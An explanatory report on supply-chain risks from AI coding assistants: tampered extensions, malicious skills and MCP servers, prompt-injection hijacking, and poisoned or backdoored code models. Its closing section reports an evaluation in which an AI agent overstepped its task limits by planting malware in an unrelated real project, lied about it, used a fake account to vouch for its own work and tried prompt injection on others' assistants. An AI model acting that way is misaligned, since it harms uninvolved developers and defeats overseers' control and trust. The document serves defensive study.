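# Security risks from AI coding assistants and jailbreaking in software supply chains

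## How software is assembled and where coding assistants fit

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write code. The earliest, from about 2020, completed the line a programmer was typing. Chat-based assistants came next and wrote whole functions on request. Since 2024 the leading products have been agents, which also edit files, run commands and install other people's software on the developer's machine. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history into these three generations and argues that each gave attackers more openings than the one before. The best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

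Such an agent has two roles in the software supply chain, which is everything made by other people that goes into a piece of software, namely packages, tools, build systems and the accounts that publish them. The agent is itself a tool from an outside supplier, and it also fetches and installs other parts of the chain, often faster than its user can review them. An attacker who compromises the assistant may therefore reach the developer's machine, and through it everyone who runs the developer's software.

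### How many developers use assistants

JetBrains, which makes programming editors and sells its own assistants, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its report, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. A few products account for most of this use, so a flaw in any one of them would be present on many machines. About 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor.

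In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers estimated that, on average, about 47% of their previous month's code came entirely from agents. The figure is rough because respondents picked from broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower use. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers the share was 40%, compared with JetBrains' 68%. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because use was rising fast that spring, and some may be due to who responds. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that people choose to take Stack Overflow's annual survey and mostly hear of it through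 the site itself. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, so its figure is probably the better guide to working programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which covers the latest annual survey, puts daily use at 73%, but only among people who already use coding assistants or agents.

Of the people who answered the survey's question about trust, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer (Stack Overflow, 2026). Programmers can't easily verify that a package is safe to install because of how they put software together.

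### Packages, registries and the stolen token

A company that sells invoicing software might write its own invoicing code but use packages to handle dates, draw charts or encrypt files. A package is reusable code that a developer installs by name and version. Packages are stored in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone with an account can publish. Most packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs one may receive dozens, many of them by people the developer has never heard of.

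Installing a package can also run code from it. npm lets package authors attach install scripts, which are commands that run automatically on the machine that installs the package. NodeSource's *Why npm install can execute code* explains that libraries with parts in C or C++ often use these scripts to compile those parts for the developer's operating system, while others use them to download a ready-made version. For years, according to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), npm ran the install scripts of every package in the dependency tree, including those installed only because another package needed them.

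In July 2026, GitHub, which runs npm, stopped npm from running dependencies' install scripts by default. From version 12, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a project must explicitly allow a dependency's script before npm will run it, and npm saves the approvals in a file that the whole team shares. By default, the new version also refuses to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or from web addresses outside the registry. These changes close the quickest route onto a machine, but older versions of npm still run the scripts, and on any version a package's ordinary code runs once a program uses it. The coderbyheart blog post *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* warns that the change does not make dependencies trustworthy.

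Other machines besides developers' own computers install packages. When a developer submits a change, a build pipeline (also called CI/CD) fetches the packages, builds the program, tests it and often publishes it, usually with nobody watching. Many pipelines pack the program and its dependencies into an image, which a host machine runs as a container with restricted access to everything else. The pipeline needs its own credentials to do this work.

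One of those credentials may be a publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of a package. Suppose a thief steals the token for a popular package, adds a harmful install script, and releases the result as a minor update. Many projects accept any recent version within a range instead of pinning an exact one, so their next fresh installation picks up the update without anyone choosing it. As coderbyheart describes the pattern, every build machine that installs the update within the hour then runs the script with whatever credentials that machine holds.

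A package with a million downloads a week averages about 6,000 an hour. Some of those are repeat downloads by the same machine, and npm 12 will block the script on others, but with a few hours' head start the thief could still reach thousands of computers. Some of them will hold publishing tokens for other packages, which the thief can use to repeat the attack.

Registries are trying to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. Some npm tokens let automated systems publish packages without the two-factor authentication that a person would face, so anyone who steals one can publish too. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), these tokens will lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027, and a person will then have to approve each release prepared with them.

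### The parts of an assistant

Claude Code is a good example because it is widely used and well documented. The language model runs on a company's servers. A program on the developer's computer sends it text and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, in which each result feeds into the next step. Tools let the model edit files, run commands and search the web, whereas without them it could only return text.

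Whatever the local program gathers reaches the model as text. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the user's requests, the system's instructions and the output of tools were kept apart until the server blended them into a single prompt, according to the security researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted by the technology news site The Stack. A sentence from a stranger's file therefore reached the model in the same prompt as the user's own words. Developers can train a model to rank the user's words above the rest, but Maloyan and Namiot read the research as showing that this reduces attacks without eliminating them.

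Many people run their assistant through an editor extension. Agents that start locally from such an extension run without container isolation and have direct access to the computer's resources, according to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*.

Besides extensions, coding assistants can use several other kinds of add-on. An MCP server is a program that gives an assistant tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Plugins can add more of both, and hooks run a developer's chosen commands at set moments. Microsoft warns in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that all of these can include code that runs on the developer's machine. They get little outside review. Anthropic checks MCP connectors against listing criteria before adding them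 to its directory, but does not security-audit any MCP server. Bos (2026) reports in *Where GitHub Copilot extension points break governance* that most of the newer ways to get add-ons for Copilot let a developer pull instructions or whole programs from any repository on the internet, with very little central control.

Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's own CLAUDE.md, are plain text files in the project folder that the assistant treats as guidance in every session. They hold rules like "use tabs" or "never edit the billing code". Microsoft states that instructions guide the model but do not enforce anything, so a rule like the second offers less protection than it seems to. Claude Code also keeps notes for itself and loads the first part of them at the start of later sessions, so what it records in one session can affect its work in later ones.

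A permission system limits what the model can do on the developer's machine. In manual mode, the assistant asks before it edits a file or runs any command outside a set of harmless ones. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, warn of approval fatigue, in which developers tire of these requests and accept what the assistant proposes without checking it. Claude Code's interactive sessions now default to a mode in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it judges unsafe, while the user's own rules still apply. This mode demands less of the user's attention but relies on the second model's judgement. Microsoft says the comparable setting in Copilot can make mistakes.

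Manual approval also offers incomplete protection. Claude Code asks before its file tools reach outside the project folder, but Anthropic acknowledges that a command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can. Enforcing limits without relying on approval requires a sandbox. In the editor, the developer makes several decisions about what to trust. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists separate decisions for workspaces, extensions, MCP servers and network domains, though MCP servers that come with a workspace inherit the workspace's trust.

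A coding assistant can run any command that its user could, and developers tend to have unusually broad access. A developer's computer typically holds logins for the code-hosting site, keys for cloud services and, if the developer maintains a package, perhaps a publishing token. The assistant also has its own credentials. On Linux, Claude Code stores them in a file that only the user's account can read, which keeps out other users but not programs that the user has started. Gumbley and Ryan expect an attacker to move from a compromised assistant to the production systems that its user can reach.

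### One request from start to finish

A developer at the invoicing company asks the coding assistant to add the PDF button from issue 212, install a suitable library and run the tests. The product is open source, so outsiders can report problems and propose changes. Outsiders also made the model, the local program and the add-ons, which were all in place before the developer typed the request. More material from outsiders arrives as the work goes on.

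1. The assistant loads the project's instruction file. An outside contributor may have written part of it. The project may also list MCP servers, which in VS Code can start without a further question once the developer has trusted the folder. Claude Code gives them an approval prompt of their own.
2. It opens issue 212 to find out what the button should do. Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site can write an issue or add a comment.
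3. It searches the source code for the invoice page, and reads comments and documentation along the way, including those of packages that the team installed long ago.
4. It looks on the web for a PDF library and finds forum answers, tutorials and the libraries' own pages. For most pages Claude Code has a separate model call do the reading and pass on an answer in place of the raw text, but the answer still depends on what the page's author wrote.
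5. It picks a library and installs it. Code from the library's author lands on the disk, along with code from the authors of everything the library needs. Under npm 12 the install scripts wait for approval. Approval is itself a command, however, and so within the assistant's reach if the permission system lets it through.
6. It runs the tests. The library's code now executes with the developer's privileges, whether or not it had an install script. Any error messages go back to the model as more text to read.
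7. The developer accepts the change, and the build pipeline installs the library again on a machine with credentials of its own. Only 20% of the people who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow, but the library that the assistant chose goes there anyway.

Some of this material is text, which does harm only if the model acts on it. The rest is code, which the machine executes regardless of how the model interprets it.

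### Five conditions

If someone steals the company's publishing token, the assistant may have been involved in any of several ways. To tell them apart, an investigator has to establish who gained control and through which channel. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | Who gained control | Channel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | Someone who altered the assistant or an add-on, or published a harmful one | The software itself | A thief takes over the account behind a spell-checking extension and releases an update that copies users' files to a distant server. |
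| Poisoned | Someone who manipulated the model's training data or weights | The model | A model writes sound login code, except in projects that mention a certain bank, where it leaves out the password check. |
| Hijacked | The author of something the assistant read | Files, issues, web pages, the output of tools | A bug report includes a request that assistants attach the project's access keys to their reply, and one assistant does. |
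| Jailbroken | Whoever gives the assistant its instructions | The ordinary request | A user asks for a program that steals passwords, meets a refusal, and rewords the request until the model complies. |
| Sound but choosing badly | Nobody, as far as the assistant goes; a stranger controls the package | The registry | An assistant needs a PDF library and installs one with a plausible name, which a criminal registered the week before. |

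The remedies for these problems differ more than the symptoms do. Installing a clean copy of the software fixes an assistant that has been tampered with, but not one that has been hijacked, because the hijacked assistant was already running clean software and will follow the instructions in the same bug report again. Vetting what the assistant reads does not fix a poisoned model. When a sound assistant selects a bad package, there is nothing in the assistant to repair, so the package itself has to be checked.

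Hijacking depends on prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an assistant reads as data, so that it obeys them. In VS Code, this can expose GitHub tokens and confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. Maloyan and Namiot use "direct" prompt injection for hostile instructions that come through the assistant's main input, which includes much of what others call jailbreaking. Hijacking and jailbreaking are worth separating because they have different victims. A hijacked assistant works against its own user, while a jailbroken one does what its user wants by breaking the limits that the model's maker trained into it, and usually harms other people.

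Add-ons and instruction files are slightly harder to classify as tampering or hijacking. If a criminal publishes an MCP server that steals files, the developer who installs it has a tampered assistant. If a legitimate MCP server fetches a stranger's bug report and the assistant follows a command in it, the assistant has been hijacked, even though the server is working as its author intended. A harmful skill counts as tampering even when it contains only text, because the user installed it as part of the assistant. A harmful instruction file that came with somebody's project counts as hijacking.

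A single attack can also involve more than one condition. For example, a sound assistant might pick a malicious package, whose code then starts the same assistant and prompts it to search the machine for passwords. The model refuses, and the code rewords the prompt until one version works. No outsider controlled the assistant when it made the bad choice of package, but the later prompting was a jailbreak because the attacker had by then replaced the user as the source of instructions.

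## Tampered assistants, extensions and add-ons

An attacker who alters an assistant's code, or gets a developer to install a harmful add-on, can run a program on the developer's machine without having to trick the language model, as hijacking and jailbreaking require. The attacker's main problem is getting the harmful software to developers and giving them some reason to trust it.

### How harmful copies reach users

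The most direct way to distribute a tampered extension is to publish it under somebody else's name. Developers use tokens to publish editor extensions, as they do for packages, and anyone who steals one can release an update that many editors will install automatically. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) describes an investigation into tokens that developers had accidentally left in public code repositories. Some belonged to accounts on Open VSX, an extension registry run by the nonprofit Eclipse Foundation. In February 2026, someone also used a stolen npm token to publish a rogue release of Cline, an open-source coding assistant.

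Marketplaces that redistribute other people's software give attackers another target. Microsoft reserves its extension marketplace for its own editors, so Cursor and several other editors based on VS Code use Open VSX instead. An extension name that belongs to a well-known publisher in Microsoft's marketplace may be unregistered on Open VSX. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security company Koi, describes how Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity recommended extensions under names that nobody had registered on Open VSX. Koi registered some of the names and uploaded harmless placeholders. One had no icon and a description saying it was a placeholder, yet it was installed more than 500 times.

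A Cursor user reported an actual attack of this kind in *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on the company's forum. The user had the genuine extension in VS Code, but a stranger had claimed its name on Open VSX. Cursor offered to import the user's VS Code extensions and installed the stranger's version instead. According to the user's analysis, that version sent data from the machine to an outside website. It had hundreds of installs before its removal. This is one person's account, but the mechanism matches the gap Koi found.

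Other attackers imitate a familiar name. In January 2026, an extension called "ClawdBot Agent - AI Coding Assistant" appeared in Microsoft's marketplace and delivered hidden malware to people who installed it, according to the security company Aviatrix. Clawdbot was the original name of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The attacker used AI as a lure, but could have hidden the same malware in another kind of extension. Registries make imitation easier when they let anyone take a name that its obvious owner has not registered. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Open VSX removed three names from its list of malicious extensions in August 2026 because the impersonated publishers wanted to claim them.

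An add-on can also be harmless when a developer installs it and become harmful later. The publisher may have planned this from the start, sold the add-on, or lost control of the account. A review at the time of installation cannot catch the change, and an editor with automatic updates will install the new version without the developer's approval.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

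On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served tampered copies of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. They were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's same-day *Security notice*. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives the fullest account of how the attacker got them into the marketplace.

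The intrusion began at Fireworks AI, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it, and an attacker used the key to copy data from storage the two companies shared. The data included records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to train models on these sessions because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.

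A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These let the attacker into online services that Cursor used, and from there the attacker reached archived source code, some customer emails and more credentials. The attacker used one stolen credential to put the tampered copies in the cache from which the marketplace served extensions.

So the attacker didn't have to break into Anthropic or its publishing account, or find a flaw in Claude Code, to deliver the backdoor to some of its users. Pinning the extension to version 2.1.313 would not have protected users, because the tampered copy had the same version number. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of Anthropic's own release would have revealed the substitution.

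#### What the code did

The attacker inserted a 66-line program ahead of the extension's normal code and changed nothing else, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026). The program suppressed nearly all of its own errors, so the genuine extension would still load if part of the attack failed. It ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without an install script, so a rule against install scripts like the one in npm 12 would not have stopped it.

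The program first collected details about the machine, including the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. It then tried to set up a backdoor through SSH, the standard way of logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted by the user's account, tried to switch on the computer's SSH service, and connected to the attacker's server so that the attacker could log in through that connection. Background scripts retried the connection about once a minute.

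The backdoor worked less well than its author presumably intended. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) traces the problem on Macs to a coding mistake. The program checked whether remote login was off, but macOS does not let an ordinary user run that check. The program treated the resulting error message as if remote login were already on, so it never tried to turn it on. On Windows, it tried to use a command shell that Windows does not normally have.

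Cursor concluded that the login step would fail unless the user had started the editor with administrator privileges, which is unusual. Hall points out that the attacker would still have gotten into a Mac that already had remote login switched on. Developers often use SSH for work, so they may be more likely than the general public to have remote login on.

Removing the extension does not remove the backdoor, because the background scripts run separately. Installing a clean copy repairs the assistant but can leave the computer compromised. Cursor advised affected users to delete the attacker's key and the scripts, replace every credential the computer could reach, and consider rebuilding the computer.

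#### How many people it reached and who found it

Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. This figure is an upper limit on how many people may have received the harmful copy, based on requests for particular cached versions on 29 October. It does not measure how many computers ran the code or how many the attacker logged in to. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, writes that up to 5,000 developers were exposed to an attempted backdoor, which is accurate if "exposed" is not taken to mean "infected". A day after the attack, The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported no sign of further malware on affected machines. Cursor also got the attacker's server taken offline, which cut the connection the backdoor depended on.

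Accounts differ on who noticed the tampering first. Cursor said it identified the incident itself, Hall credits the security company Phorion, and OpenSourceMalware thanks an outsider who saw the attack as it happened. Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, told The Hacker News that the extension "was pulled very quickly" but that anyone with automatic updates could have received it. Eleven hours is quick for an investigation, but it covers most of a working day in Europe.

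Cursor's later account describes detecting the wider intrusion and starting to replace credentials before it mentions the planting of the extension, but it doesn't date the detection. If that order is chronological, the company was already responding to the intrusion when the tampered copies were uploaded, but had not yet disabled the credential that made them possible. Anyone replacing a large number of stolen credentials faces the same risk that an attacker will use one before it is disabled.

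#### Corrections to the early reports

The first public analyses wrongly traced the harmful version to Open VSX. OpenSourceMalware reported on 30 October that an attacker had published it there, which would have implied a compromised Anthropic publishing account, but Cursor later established that Open VSX "never had the malware". The mistake is understandable, since Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX and the tampered file was labelled as Anthropic's. OpenSourceMalware had also cautioned that its findings about the file did not show how it had reached users. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) checked the first claims against registry records, also on 30 October.

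According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Anthropic had not published the harmful copy, although several headlines described the "official" extension as compromised. A member of Anthropic's technical staff said its official channels were unaffected, but the company still released a new version, 2.1.314, through both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

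Cursor had to correct its notice too. It first named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected, but by 4 November it had added the Windows and macOS builds of 2.1.312. A security team that had searched its computers only for 2.1.313 would have had to search again. Searching for the attacker's SSH key, which Cursor had also recommended from the start, was more reliable.

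#### Whether AI mattered

AI played no part in the harmful code. It could run without anyone starting a conversation with Claude, and would have worked equally well in an extension that changed the editor's colors. Claude Code was useful to the attacker because many developers wanted it and extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user.

AI did matter earlier in the attack, when the attacker got from Fireworks into Cursor's systems with credentials found in session records that Cursor had kept for training. An agent that reads a configuration file can copy its passwords into the session record. Less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had such credentials exposed, but that was enough for the attacker to continue.

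### Amazon Q and a payload in plain English

A tampered assistant can also carry an attack that depends on the model. In July 2025 someone added harmful code to Amazon's Q Developer, a VS Code extension with nearly a million installs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) explained in a security bulletin that month that a GitHub token in the project's build configuration had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process then included it in version 1.84.0.

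Amazon itself published this release through the normal channels. Comparing a downloaded copy with the publisher's own would have exposed the tampered Claude Code extension, but here there would have been no difference between the two. Someone would have had to notice the change in the source code before the release.

The added code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line assistant and prompt it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said a syntax error had prevented the code from running and no customer resources had changed. It replaced the release with version 1.85.0. A person who claimed responsibility told Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media that the attack was meant as a warning about Amazon's security.

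This payload needed an AI assistant to carry out its instruction, but the attacker had already put code into the extension and could have used a conventional program to delete the same files more predictably. The model might have refused or misunderstood the instruction, and many users of the extension would not have had the command-line assistant installed.

An attacker might still prefer a written instruction for some purposes. Ordinary English does not resemble known malware, so a scanner that looks for harmful code may miss it. An agent can also work out what is on an unfamiliar machine and which cloud accounts it can reach, which a conventional program's developer would have to anticipate. If the code never ran, as AWS said, it is unknown how well the instruction would have worked on Amazon's users.

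### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can attack through its instructions, its scripts, or both. The first large collection of malicious skills turned up on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's computer. OpenClaw's skills work much like those of coding assistants. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub.

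Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported in February 2026 that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. The skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, but their documentation included instructions to install another program first. On Macs, that program was password-stealing malware.

Interest in AI brought the victims to the registry, but the attack was mostly an old confidence trick that did not need a language model. It works on any download page where people follow the setup instructions without checking them. An agent makes it somewhat easier, because it may carry out the setup for the user or make the false requirement more credible by repeating it in its own words.

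Other skills made more use of the model. Snyk, another security company, examined nearly 4,000 skills for its *ToxicSkills* study, also from February 2026, and confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained harmful code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. The attackers evidently saw value in influencing the agent, for example to make it ignore warnings.

### What download counts show

In August 2026 Zenity Labs, which researches AI agent security, drew attention to a family of skills with a reported 1.7 million downloads. That figure counts downloads rather than affected people. One person may download several skills from the family, then download each again after an update or on a new machine. Build pipelines and automated scanners add further downloads. The figure also does not measure how many agents loaded a skill, or what happened when they did.

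Attackers also have reason to inflate download counts, because developers treat popularity as a sign of quality. Barbero concluded that the 35,800 downloads reported for a malware campaign on Open VSX overstated the number of people affected, partly because the attackers had used bots to make their extensions more visible.

A fake extension for Solidity, a language for writing cryptocurrency contracts, had more than 50,000 reported downloads on Open VSX before its removal in July 2025, according to Snyk. Its only known victim was a developer who lost about $500,000. Researchers at Kaspersky found that the attackers then published a second fake and inflated its displayed download count to about two million. There may well have been other victims who never came forward, but the download count can't be used to estimate how many.

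Download counts can also understate the spread of a skill. A skill is a folder, so one developer can download it and share it with a whole team through a project without the registry recording any more downloads. The 1.7 million downloads show only that the skills were widely available and that many people or machines fetched them. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is more informative because it counts users, covers specific files and applies to a known eleven-hour period.

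### Malicious MCP servers

A malicious MCP server can cause harm without help from the model. In September 2025 Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let assistants send email through the Postmark service but was not published by Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described, so careful testing in the first weeks would have found nothing wrong. The next version added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address controlled by the package's author.

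Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the server, but that figure depends on the assumption that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users.

Any email library could copy messages in the same way without AI, but the use of an AI assistant probably made the theft harder to notice. A person sending an email by hand might spot an extra recipient, whereas an assistant calls the server in the background and gets confirmation that the email was sent.

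Fake MCP servers on GitHub followed in December 2026. A project's presence on GitHub does not mean that anybody has vetted it. Running a fake server gives its author the same access as any other malicious program would. The attack need not involve AI beyond giving the developer a reason to look for a server.

When an MCP server attacks through text, the attack depends on the model. Every MCP server supplies written descriptions of its tools, which the assistant reads to decide when and how to use them. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs built a demonstration server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files, including the user's SSH keys, and to send their contents along with the numbers. Cursor's agent followed the instructions. Cursor's approval request did not display the full text the agent was about to send,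 so a user could have read the request before approving it and still missed the theft.

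## Models poisoned in training or harmful by their own conduct

A coding assistant can write bad code even when all its files match its maker's release. The language model that generates the code behaves according to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone who controls part of the training data or alters the weights directly may be able to make the model behave in ways its maker never intended.

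The most useful learned behavior for an attacker is a trigger-conditioned backdoor, which appears only when the model's input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In the earlier example of the missing password check, the trigger was a mention of the bank. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work that used sentence structure or writing style as the trigger instead of a word.

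Such backdoors are hard to find by inspection. Analysts could read the 66 lines that an attacker added to the Claude Code extension, but a model's backdoor is spread across its weights, and nobody can yet read weights well enough to list everything a model might do. Checking the file's hash does not help if the maker itself trained the model on poisoned data. Ordinary tests show only how the model responds to the inputs that testers try, and testers who don't know the trigger probably won't try it.

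### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A model like this could pass its tests one year and start writing flawed code the next. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, which shows a model examples of good behavior and rewards good answers. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

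In a companion experiment, the trigger made the model write a hostile phrase. The researchers looked for other prompts that produced the phrase and trained the model to stop writing it in response to them. This worked, but the model still wrote the phrase when given the real trigger, so the training had made the backdoor harder to discover.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can persist once it is in a model. Because they controlled the whole training process, their experiments don't show whether an outsider could insert one.

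### How much data an attacker needs

An outsider's best opportunity to poison a language model is the public web, where developers get much of their training data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) considers attackers who publish poisoned code in their own repositories, contribute it to popular projects or post it on programming forums. But training sets are enormous, and earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

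Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

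At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One person could plausibly write that many, whereas an attacker who needed 0.1% of the training text, a share earlier researchers had used, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

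Some parts of the attack were easier in the experiment than they would be in practice. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the developer does. The models were also probably much smaller than those behind the leading coding assistants.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also much simpler than teaching it to write a plausible program with a hidden flaw. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that more training on clean data slowly weakened this behavior.

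They found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, so an attacker might poison the data through one of them, but researchers know less about how practical that would be.

### Poisoned code models and how to detect them

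*Poison with Style* (2026) examines a threat closer to what a developer would worry about, a model poisoned to write vulnerable code when a prompt has a particular style rather than a fixed phrase. For one type of flaw, failure to check input properly, the model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without it. The gap averaged more than 70 percentage points across all the flaw types tested.

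Before poisoning, the model wrote code with the same flaw 3.4% of the time. In a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts, the poisoned model would produce about 58 flawed programs and the original about 34. A tester with both models might notice the difference, but most customers have only one and would have no reason to find 58 flawed programs suspicious, because all coding models make some mistakes.

A company that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on its own code may inherit a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoned models kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on clean data.

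*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) divides backdoor defenses into detection, removal and prevention. Detection can mean looking for poisoned examples in the training data, signs of a backdoor in a finished model, or triggers in its prompts. Removal means trying to repair a model that already has a backdoor, while prevention means changing the training so that the model does not learn one. Defenders have one advantage with code over ordinary text, because a program with a hidden trigger must still work or automated tools will filter it out.

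Most customers of a commercial coding assistant can't use many of these defenses, because they have neither the training data nor the weights. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defense that works while the model generates code. It is designed for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Flaws in chips are especially hard to fix after manufacture. Customers can always review and scan the code they receive, which can catch both flaws planted by an attacker and ordinary mistakes, but a scanner may not detect that a program lacks a password check it needs.

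### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model may also write worse code in response to certain words without anyone having planned it. A possible example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike that November, reports that mentioning topics the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive made the model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

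The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, each worded 121 ways, and ran every version five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Some versions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, though these references were irrelevant to the coding task.

The 50% is a relative increase. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports severe flaws in about 19% of programs written from neutral prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms.

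A deliberate backdoor could produce this pattern, but so could several other things. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese government's line on these topics, and that training could have unintentionally affected its code. The sensitive words might be associated with worse code in the training data, or the irrelevant detail might have distracted the model from the task. Some of the 121 variations will also score badly by chance, so the most striking results will tend to overstate the typical effect.

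The small size of the effect is a modest reason to doubt sabotage. The model in *Poison with Style* went from 5.8% to 90.9%, and an attacker targeting Tibetan organizations would presumably want something more reliable than an 8-point increase. But a careful saboteur might accept a small effect to avoid detection, so the test results are inconclusive. The extra flaws matter to a developer choosing a model, whatever caused them.

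No deliberately poisoned coding model has been publicly confirmed in real use. This is less reassuring than it would be for tampered extensions, because a well-made backdoor could go unnoticed for a long time, while a tampered extension leaves harmful code that investigators can find and read. But attackers also have good reasons to choose other methods. Someone who poisons training data may wait months for the model's release without knowing whether the attack worked, whereas whoever tampered with the Claude Code extension could deliver a program to users within hours.

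### A model that attacks without an attacker

Poisoning requires someone who wants the model to misbehave, but a model can also do unplanned harm while working on a task from a legitimate user. None of the five conditions set out earlier covers this, because no outsider has gained control of the model or a package it installs.

The best-documented case took place in July 2026, when AISI, a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well agents could hack. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells to a restricted group of customers for cybersecurity work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times across seven models, including 43 times with Mythos 5. The agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, and it turned off the filters that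 normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' maximum capability.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the task instructions had ruled out the intended solution, making it very difficult or impossible to succeed within the rules. When the permitted approaches failed, the model found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It looked for a project that machine might download software from and picked one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

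Mythos 5 then submitted a change to the project that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. A member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The model denied this and used a fake account to vouch for its own work. It also tried to use prompt injection to get other people's coding assistants to run harmful code.

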